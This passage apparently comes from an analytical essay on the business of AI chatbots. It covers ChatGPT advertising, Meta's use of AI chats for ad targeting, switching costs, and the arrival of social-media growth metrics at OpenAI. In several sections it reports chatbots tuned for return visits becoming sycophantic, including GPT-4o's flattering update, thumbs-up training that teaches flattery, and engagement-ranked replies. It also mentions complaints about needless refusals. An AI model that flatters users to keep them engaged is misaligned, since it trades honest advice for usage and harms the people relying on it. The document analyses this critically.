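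The researchers also looked for signs that ads had made ChatGPT less useful. Because OpenAI introduced ads country by country, the researchers could compare unpaid visits from ChatGPT to shops in countries with ads and in the EU, which did not have them yet. These visits fell by an estimated 5.9% in the first 13 weeks, with a range from a 12.6% fall to a 1.2% rise. Adjusting for the faster spread of ChatGPT in North America increased the estimated fall to between 7.2% and 8.4%, with ranges that excluded zero.

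This could mean that some people trusted or used ChatGPT's shopping advice less, or that they clicked on the ads instead. The ads also may not have caused the change. The method requires visits in countries with and without ads to have followed similar trends before the ads began, and four of the five groups of countries that got ads failed that test when checked separately. The combined test found no clear difference, but it is unreliable, because it did find one in 49 of 100 simulated launches without any ads. People who did reach the shops through unpaid links were as likely to buy as before.

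The paper compares OpenAI's cost of about $5 a year per free user with roughly $1 in advertising revenue. At current returns, OpenAI would need more than seven ads for every shopping query to cover its costs, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, gli annunci rendono quasi tre volte meno di Google*. OpenAI reportedly projects $102 billion in advertising revenue for 2030, which Kaiser and Schulze equate to about $40 per free user.

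More use could account for only a small part of a fortyfold increase. If everyone sent twice as many messages and saw twice as many ads, revenue per user would rise to about $2 and costs to about $10. OpenAI therefore has to make each message worth more to advertisers, by showing more ads, targeting them better or bringing them closer to the answers. This gives it more reason to weaken its promise to keep answers independent than its promise about time spent.

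Schulze and Kaiser argue that ads within the answers might sell more but would make people trust ChatGPT less. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of the same problem, describes a similar trade-off, in which advertising can pay for a more capable chatbot but reduce how much of that capability is used to help the user. Advertising can also give more people access while leaving some people worse off, including subscribers who see no ads.

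OpenAI still separates ads from answers, but it plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people, according to its *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*. In one small test, clicking an ad opens a separate conversation with an advertiser-sponsored chatbot. ChatGPT's own answers stay unchanged, but users may easily forget that the other chatbot represents the seller.

### Meta's use of AI chats

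Meta can make money from a conversation without putting an ad in it. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who asked about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects. The change initially excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists this personalization across Meta's apps among companies' official positions as of May 2026.

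For Meta, $r$ in the advertising formula therefore includes whatever a message adds to the value of ads elsewhere. Each new message probably adds less as a conversation goes on, and the drop is probably quick. Once Meta knows that someone is planning a hiking trip, another twenty messages about the route may give advertisers little more to use, but each reply still costs money. Meta gains more when people raise new subjects and reveal new interests, so time spent would be a poor measure of how valuable these chats are to it.

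Ad revenue from the feed can then cover the cost of the chatbot. Meta pays the inference cost once and can use what it learns to select ads over weeks of scrolling, where each further post costs almost nothing. But people who know this may become more guarded. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that users with privacy concerns may withhold details that an assistant needs to give good advice.

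## Competition between chatbots and the cost of switching

A company that pushes engagement too far risks losing users to a rival only if they can easily leave. Someone who disliked Facebook could delete their account in minutes, but their friends would still be there. Economists say a product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Network effects add to the switching cost, which is whatever a user loses or must do to move to a rival product.

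### Collective traps on TikTok and Instagram

If people keep using a product they could drop, we can normally infer that they are better off with it. Network effects can make that inference wrong, because someone may use Instagram only because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They asked how students valued four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations: leaving alone, leaving while the researchers also offered other participants at their university money to leave, and everyone leaving together.

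Students had no reason to exaggerate the payment they would need to leave by themselves, because the researchers would later pick a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving while others get offers to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
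| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

These figures also imply a price for being left out. Let $u_1$ be what a user gets from TikTok, and $u_0$ what they would get if they alone gave it up, both compared with a world where nobody on campus has it. Then

$$u_1 - u_0 = \$55, \qquad u_1 = -\$24, \qquad u_0 = -\$79$$

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) found that the average TikTok user would rather the app disappeared, but that being the only one without it would be more than three times as bad as having it around. The average Instagram user valued the app's existence at −$6 and being the only one without it at −$53. Among users who wished an app gone, the most common reason for still using it was fear of missing out, cited by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

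Students might have doubted that a mass departure would happen, since it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. On average they gave it about a 45% chance for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were even more eager for everyone to leave. Students still placed a large positive value on map apps, which have little social side, when asked the same questions. This counts against the idea that they just disliked phones or misread the questions.

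The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with the 60% who put a negative price on it. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure (57%) than the pricing measure did. Students may also fear missing out more than older adults do. Still, the experiment offers some support for Haidt's argument that Instagram can hurt girls who stay off it, although it measured what people would pay rather than their mental health.

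### Why one person can leave a chatbot

If a student's classmates all stopped using ChatGPT, it would explain chemistry to her just as well as before. Someone who uses a chatbot alone wouldn't lose touch with friends by switching to another, so there is no direct network effect.

A weaker version of the trap could still apply to chatbots in general. A student whose classmates all use AI for their essays may feel she has to use it too, even if she wishes none of them did. But that pressure doesn't tie her to ChatGPT, because she could use Gemini or Claude instead.

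Companies can also build network effects into a chatbot. On Meta's AI Studio, people make characters that others can talk to, so each new creator gives everyone else more choice. If colleagues shared projects or group conversations in a chatbot, anyone who switched to another would lose that connection with those who stayed.

A large company can also train on more user feedback to improve its chatbot and attract more users. A person who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that such feedback gave daily active users "a 'wow' bump". But the feedback did little to improve the model's test scores, so it seems to have made ChatGPT more appealing without necessarily making it more capable.

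### Memory, attachment and default settings

After a year of conversations, ChatGPT may have a record of a user's job, medical history and preference for short answers. A new chatbot has no such record, and Android Authority describes saved memory and chat history as a reason people stick with one service.

Rivals have tried to remove that obstacle. On 2 March 2026, Anthropic gave free users of Claude a memory feature and a way to import memories from other chatbots. Users paste a prompt from Anthropic into ChatGPT to get a list of what it has stored about them, then copy the list into Claude (MacRumors, *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users*, 2026). Google announced a similar tool for Gemini later that month in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). Users can also bring their whole chat history to Gemini, but they have to export it from the other service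 and upload the file themselves.

Importing memories this way probably takes only a few minutes. But the list contains only what the old chatbot writes when asked, so it may leave things out or get them wrong. The import also can't reproduce the old chatbot's manner, which comes largely from training, so it would have done little to console the people who petitioned OpenAI to keep GPT-4o.

Users' attachment to a chatbot is probably the hardest switching cost to remove. But people can be more attached to a particular model than to the company behind it, and OpenAI itself removed that reason to stay for some users when it retired GPT-4o.

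Being able to move their data helps chatbot users far more than it helps social media users. A Facebook user can download their photos, but to keep in touch from another service with friends who stay on Facebook, they would need interoperability, which lets people on different services communicate with each other. A US Senate bill, the ACCESS Act, would require online communication services to be interoperable, but Bursztyn and colleagues noted in June 2026 that the bill was still in committee and that earlier versions had failed.

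In the EU, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and take it elsewhere. That should cover the messages someone typed, but European regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred about a person, and a chatbot's memory may mix provided and inferred data. The Digital Markets Act requires continuous, real-time access to data, but only from companies the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers".

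These rules matter because companies have a commercial reason to help people switch to their chatbots, but lose business if they help them leave. The import tools from Anthropic and Google work only as long as a rival's chatbot lists its memories when asked. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse, users would have to rely on their legal rights and whatever export tools OpenAI offered.

People may also use a chatbot because it comes with a product they already use. Google planned to replace Google Assistant with Gemini in 2026, and PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* expects this to increase Gemini's use without people having to change their habits. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office, but Copilot had only 1.5% of web visits to AI assistants in September 2026. That figure doesn't count people who use it inside other Microsoft products.

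### How much people move between chatbots

Many people already use several chatbots. In a February 2026 survey of American adults, 44% said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot. The shares for all seven chatbots in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) add up to 116%. About half of adults use any chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), so the average user uses about 2.3 chatbots. Some may use their second or third very rarely.

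The overlap is larger among enthusiasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Of 170 active users, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months. The survey also suggests that habit matters. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with another. But some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have left, which would raise the average of those who remained.

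People can try a rival chatbot without using their old one less. Apptopia (2026) compared the time people spent in a chatbot app during the 30 days before and after they downloaded another. In every combination but one, they spent more time in the original app afterwards. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. The comparison has no control group, and people may download a second chatbot when they need AI more anyway.

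ChatGPT's share of the market depends heavily on what one counts.

| What the firm counts | Period | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|
| Web visits (Similarweb) | October 2025 | 71.8% |
| Web visits (Similarweb) | September 2026 | 56.4% |
| Users worldwide (Sensor Tower) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% |
| Web and app sessions across six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | About 81% |

The Sensor Tower figure comes from PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, and the Graphite figure from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). People's use of several chatbots could explain much of the gap between the two figures. If everyone opened ChatGPT eight times a week and Gemini twice, each would have half of the combined user count, but ChatGPT would have 80% of the sessions.

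ChatGPT's share of web visits fell even though its visits rose from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, as visits to Gemini and Claude grew much faster. Its share has recovered a little from a low of 53.7% in April, according to Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced the more flattering GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

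On 1 December Sam Altman went further and declared a "code red". Google had just released Gemini 3, and the Gemini app was growing from 650 million to more than 750 million monthly users within a quarter, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also wanted OpenAI to pause its video generator, Sora, for eight weeks.

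The alarms had mixed effects at OpenAI. Altman asked for a faster and more reliable chatbot that could handle a wider range of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Users would welcome these ordinary improvements on reflection. But he also asked for more personalization and greater use of the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Competition also delayed ChatGPT's advertisements, though they appeared only ten weeks after his memo.

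Turley's message shows that OpenAI's managers connected a safer model with weaker appeal, but not that safety made people dissatisfied. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and a model can be cold or unhelpful without being more honest.

The pressure continued into 2026. ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and subscriber cancellations remained a problem, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). By then, much of the competition was over coding tools. Calcalist quotes OpenAI executive Fidji Simo telling staff, "We are very much acting as if it's a code red."

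### Whether easy exit discourages flattery

If people can leave easily, a company should lose users when it makes its chatbot manipulative or irritating. But it could also lose them by making the chatbot less flattering, if they choose by how pleasant the replies are.

A small model shows when each argument holds. Suppose a rival leads someone's current chatbot by $a$ points in immediate appeal and by $v$ points in lasting value, such as sounder decisions. If the person gives lasting value a weight of $k$ and the switching cost is $s$, they move when

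$$(1-k)\,a + k\,v > s$$

Now suppose a flattering chatbot leads a candid one by four points in immediate appeal but trails it by six in lasting value.

| | Leaves the candid chatbot if | Leaves the flattering chatbot if |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost of 2 | $k$ is below 20% | $k$ is above 60% |
| No switching cost | $k$ is below 40% | $k$ is above 40% |

With a switching cost of two points, anyone whose $k$ is between 20% and 60% stays with whichever chatbot they started with. Removing that cost lets people switch in either direction, so tools for importing memories don't by themselves favour candour or flattery. The outcome depends on how much weight people give to lasting value, which depends in turn on whether they can see that value when they choose.

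Whether competition between chatbots rewards competence probably varies by task. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether a chatbot's code works, so competition should favor chatbots that code well. But someone who asks whether to leave their husband may not know for years whether the advice was good.

People who use several chatbots can also choose a different one for each question. They can compare answers, which makes mistakes and flattery easier to spot. But they can also keep asking until a chatbot agrees with them, and the company whose chatbot disagreed would then get fewer return visits, even if it kept them as customers.

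Claude's growth suggests that people sometimes choose a chatbot for reasons beyond pleasant replies. In February 2026 Anthropic advertised Claude as ad-free just as ChatGPT began showing ads. Weeks later Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store. Over the eleven months to September, its share of web visits rose from 2.3% to 9.6%. Its popularity with programmers also contributed, so these figures don't measure how many people chose it on principle.

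Competition may discourage flattery less than other chatbot flaws. When Awan and colleagues asked people for the most frustrating limitation of chatbots, only 5 of 170 answers mentioned sycophancy, while 38 mentioned made-up facts and 26 mentioned censorship, including needless refusals. A company guided by these complaints would work on accuracy and refusals long before flattery. OpenAI's A/B test before the April 2025 update also supports this view, since testers returned more often to the version that flattered them.

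Better evidence would come from following the people who left ChatGPT after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Researchers could run the same sycophancy test on GPT-5 and the chatbots these people moved to. If most of them chose a more agreeable chatbot than GPT-5, even after accounting for price, speed and coding ability, that would support the fear that competition rewards flattery. If they chose one at least as candid, GPT-5's candour probably did not drive them away. Awan and colleagues found that 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude came from ChatGPT, but 14 people are too few to settle this, and the survey did not measure how agreeable each chatbot was.

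A randomized comparison would be stronger still. OpenAI could give some randomly chosen users a less agreeable version of the same model and, with users' permission, have an outside firm record which other chatbots they opened. Since the versions would otherwise be alike, the difference in agreeableness would explain any extra use of rivals.

Such a test would need to run for many months, because people notice a compliment immediately but may take much longer to notice bad advice. As with Facebook's test of removing quality terms, the first month's results alone could mislead a company. It might wrongly conclude that its users wanted flattery and would leave for a rival if its chatbot were candid.

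## Growth practices and executives moving into AI companies

Companies that run short tests and judge them by how many users return are using a method that consumer internet companies developed before chatbots existed. The industry calls this work "growth". Hundreds of former Meta employees have joined OpenAI, and some of their colleagues worry that they brought social media's habits with them.

### How Facebook worked on growth

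Facebook set up a growth team in the late 2000s, under the executive Chamath Palihapitiya, to increase the number of people who used the site. Managers of a growth team choose a measure of use, such as daily active users, and set a target for it. The team looks for early behaviour that predicts whether a new user will stay. Palihapitiya later said that at Facebook this was making seven friends within ten days. The team then A/B tests many small changes and keeps the ones that raise the chosen measure.

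Much of the work is about retention. Facebook's teams experimented with what notifications contained and how often people got them, according to Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*. One of their targets was "L6/7", the share of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days. If $p_k$ is the share who logged in on exactly $k$ days, and "six" means at least six, then

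$$\text{L6/7} = p_6 + p_7 \qquad\qquad \text{average daily share} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} k\,p_k$$

The two measures can favour different projects. The example below uses an invented product with 1,000 users.

| | New feature | Extra notification |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes their behaviour | 100 people go from one day a week to three | 50 people go from five days a week to six |
| Change in average daily users | +29 | +7 |
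| Change in L6/7 | None | +5 percentage points |

A team targeting L6/7 would choose the notification, even though the feature brings in four times as many extra visits. The team gains most from people who are already close to daily use, whether or not another visit would benefit them.

Machine learning made the testing much faster. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had worked on increasing ad clicks in Microsoft's search engine, joined Facebook in 2012 to do similar work. Within a year his team could build, train and test a new model in one week instead of six to eight. He later built a platform that let engineers with little AI experience do the same, and by mid-2016 they had used it to train over a million models.

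Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams A/B tested each new model and dropped it if engagement fell too far. Facebook also applied this test to models meant to catch posts that broke its rules, so it could drop even a model that caught them well.

Growth tools could also spread things the company did not want. In 2016 a Facebook researcher, Monica Lee, found that 64% of the times people joined extremist groups, they did so through the site's recommendation tools. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have found the groups anyway, but a team with a target for group membership could have counted every one of those joins as a success.

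### Usage metrics reach OpenAI

OpenAI was a research laboratory when Nick Turley joined in the summer of 2022, after working at Dropbox and Instacart. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial at the time". Researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was, and he recalled them asking why usage mattered.

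The question was reasonable for a laboratory, but a company with millions of customers needs some of these numbers. If people suddenly stop coming back after an update, something may be broken. Gade's engineers at Facebook got alerts for much the same purpose. By April 2025, return rates mattered more. HH did well on them in its A/B test. Staff who then tried it distrusted its tone, but OpenAI released it anyway.

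Kevin Weil, who had run product development at Instagram and Twitter, became OpenAI's chief product officer in 2024. Soon afterwards he wrote a long memo about getting ChatGPT to a billion weekly users and making it pass the "toothbrush test", Google co-founder Larry Page's term for products people use daily. The technology news site The Information reported on the memo in an article that Parekh (2025) quotes at length in *AI*. According to one former employee, some executives, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, thought OpenAI should focus on building a good product that would attract users rather than on the number of users.

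Weil and Murati could have agreed about most changes, since a better chatbot usually attracts more people. Their approaches conflict when a change brings people back without improving the answers, as HH's flattery seems to have done.

In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. It isn't clear whether Statsig was the firm OpenAI had contracted in 2023. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, had spent about a decade at Meta, and OpenAI made him chief technology officer of applications. In a May 2026 reorganization, Raji took charge of a group combining infrastructure, ads, data science and growth, according to AIChief's *OpenAI reshuffles leaders to conquer AI agent race*. By then OpenAI had adopted the method's main parts: usage targets, frequent experiments and a group responsible for growth.

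### Who moved, and from where

In October 2025, The Information counted about 630 former Meta employees on LinkedIn who worked at OpenAI, roughly a fifth of its 3,000 employees. They had their own channel on OpenAI's Slack. The count includes former Meta employees from any job, so it does not show how many had worked on growth or engagement.

Google supplied more of OpenAI's staff than Meta did, accounting for about a quarter of hires, according to a Business Insider analysis quoted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half of the people OpenAI hired over three years. OpenAI would have struggled to grow from 1,000 to more than 4,000 employees without hiring from these companies.

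Fidji Simo was the most prominent of the former Meta employees. She spent a decade at the company, rose to run the Facebook app, and then led the grocery-delivery company Instacart through its 2023 stock market listing. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that she would head a new Applications division, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*. At her first company-wide meeting, she told staff she wanted to do things differently than she had at Meta. Two employees told The Information that some staff were not reassured by this.

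Simo came to oversee more than half of OpenAI's workforce, but she went on medical leave in April 2026. According to Hinchliffe's *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (2026), Simo gave up her full-time role in July and became a part-time adviser, and most of her duties went to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Cadena 3's *Nscale incorpora a Fidji Simo, ex OpenAI, en su junta directiva* reported that she was still advising OpenAI in September, when she joined the board of the data-centre company Nscale.

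Several other senior hires had also left or changed jobs by then.

| Person | Earlier work | Role at OpenAI | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Weil | Product development at Instagram and Twitter | Chief product officer, then head of science projects | Announced departure in April 2026 |
| Vijaye Raji | Meta, Statsig | Chief technology officer of applications | Also running ads, data science and growth from May 2026 |
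| Kate Rouch | Meta | Chief marketing officer | Stepped down by May 2026 |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Machine learning and responsible AI at Facebook | Head of recruiting | In that role in October 2025 |
| Chloé Bakalar | Responsible AI at Meta | AI ethics lead | Left by September 2026 |
| Christina MacDonald | Lawyer at TikTok | Lead counsel for ads and shopping | In that role in January 2026 |

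Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) covered Weil's exit, and Digiday's *OpenAI’s countdown* covered MacDonald's role. News Anyway's *Brad Lightcap Leaves OpenAI Ahead of $852bn IPO Push* (2026) reported that Bakalar had joined only in August 2025, after about six years at Meta, and had examined people's relationships with AI.

Other AI companies have hired from social media. Anthropic made Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, its chief product officer in 2024. Character.AI appointed Karandeep Anand, a former Meta vice-president, as chief executive in 2025. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google to start the company and returned to Google in 2024. Safety staff also move between AI companies. News Anyway reports that Jan Leike and Andrea Vallone went from OpenAI to Anthropic.

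*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie et al.) lists three of its 22 authors as having left Meta, with Zhongyao Ma and Alexander McCauley now at OpenAI and Anchit Gupta at xAI. These moves may matter more than an executive's because the three have worked on training a chatbot for engagement. They have also worked on a project that found thumbs-up ratings can teach a model to flatter, which would be useful to anyone trying to prevent flattery. The paper does not describe their new roles.

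Some AI companies don't need to hire anyone to acquire these practices. Google owns YouTube, Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and xAI bought X in 2025.

### Whether hiring explains what the companies do

The timing does not fit very well with the idea that OpenAI optimizes for engagement because it hired people from Meta. Turley, who oversaw both the early use of audience figures and the April 2025 update, had come from Dropbox and Instacart. OpenAI released HH about two weeks before it announced Simo's appointment. Weil and many other former Meta employees were already there and may have influenced the decision, but the Times investigation does not attribute it to them.

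AI companies can also optimize for engagement without hiring from social media companies. The companion app Chai was selecting replies by predicted engagement in 2023, before OpenAI had an Applications division. The data was available, the method was fairly simple, and the company wanted users to come back.

Commercial pressure more likely caused both the hiring and the metrics. Once OpenAI had a popular product and needed revenue, it had reason to count its users and to recruit people who had run products of that size. The goal of raising daily active users by 5% came after Simo arrived and as Google was catching up, so either could have prompted it.

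The imported practices probably still affected how OpenAI responded. A company under pressure could set a target for correct answers or completed tasks instead of daily users. Weil's memo and Turley's account of the measurement contract are the best evidence that specific people brought in a particular way of judging success. Some colleagues objected in both cases.

Sora, OpenAI's video app, is a less clear case. OpenAI launched it in September 2025 with a feed of AI-generated clips, days after Meta released a similar feed called Vibes. Some OpenAI staff doubted that the company could handle the problems of a social network, particularly moderating comments and messages. The app clearly resembles Meta's products, but Sam Altman, who never worked at Meta, defended it himself. He told staff that people would want light-hearted content even in a world with superintelligence. By April 2026, OpenAI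 had announced plans to discontinue Sora.

At the beginning of 2025, an employee task force surveyed colleagues about whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's. The task force later broadened the survey to cover big technology companies in general, and also asked what was good about people's previous workplaces. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Information that the company hires for "diverse perspectives" and welcomes "open debate".

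People who have worked at Meta may be better at spotting trouble because they have seen it before. Quiñonero Candela built Facebook's targeting systems, then led a team that studied their effects on society after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal in 2018. Bakalar's years in responsible AI were directly relevant to a chatbot that some users were falling in love with.

But Quiñonero Candela's time at Facebook also shows how little such experience can achieve without authority. Hao found that his team focused mainly on whether algorithms treated groups of people unfairly, rather than on misinformation. She reported that Facebook's leaders had repeatedly weakened or halted work on misinformation when it threatened growth. A separate task force had concluded that reducing polarization would mean accepting lower engagement. Safety staff therefore need, above all, the authority to stop a launch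 that does well in an A/B test. OpenAI promised in May 2025 that concerns about a model's behaviour could block such a launch.

### "Healthy engagement" and task success

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". The company also tracks return visits.

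These two measures can give different answers. Consider three invented people over one week:

| | Priya | Tom | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they use ChatGPT for | Fixing one spreadsheet | A new work problem each day | Asking each night if his ex will come back |
| Days used | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Total minutes | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Did what they came for | Yes | Yes | Yes, if he came for reassurance |

If success is measured by return visits, Priya looks like a failure, and Tom and Leo look the same. Asking people whether they did what they came for would correctly count Priya as a success, but it still wouldn't reveal Leo's problem. Task success works well as a measure when a task has a clear end and the user can judge the result. For personal conversations, OpenAI would need to ask users later, perhaps after a month, whether the conversations had helped.

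OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for how often people do what they came for, or said what it does when an update raises return visits but lowers task success. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether "healthy engagement" changes any decisions. YouTube's survey-based "valued watchtime" also had weaknesses, but the company explained how it worked.

ChatGPT now suggests taking a break during long sessions. YouTube and Instagram introduced similar reminders years earlier. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change what the model learned to say in training.

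OpenAI's growing interest in business customers could make task success matter more. In the May 2026 reorganization, Turley moved from running ChatGPT to the enterprise division, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an agentic future*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Brockman has since been building a leadership team that he hopes will overtake Anthropic in selling to businesses. Employers can check whether a tool gets work done, and they don't want to pay staff to spend more time on it than necessary, but people who use ChatGPT on their own have no employer checking the results.
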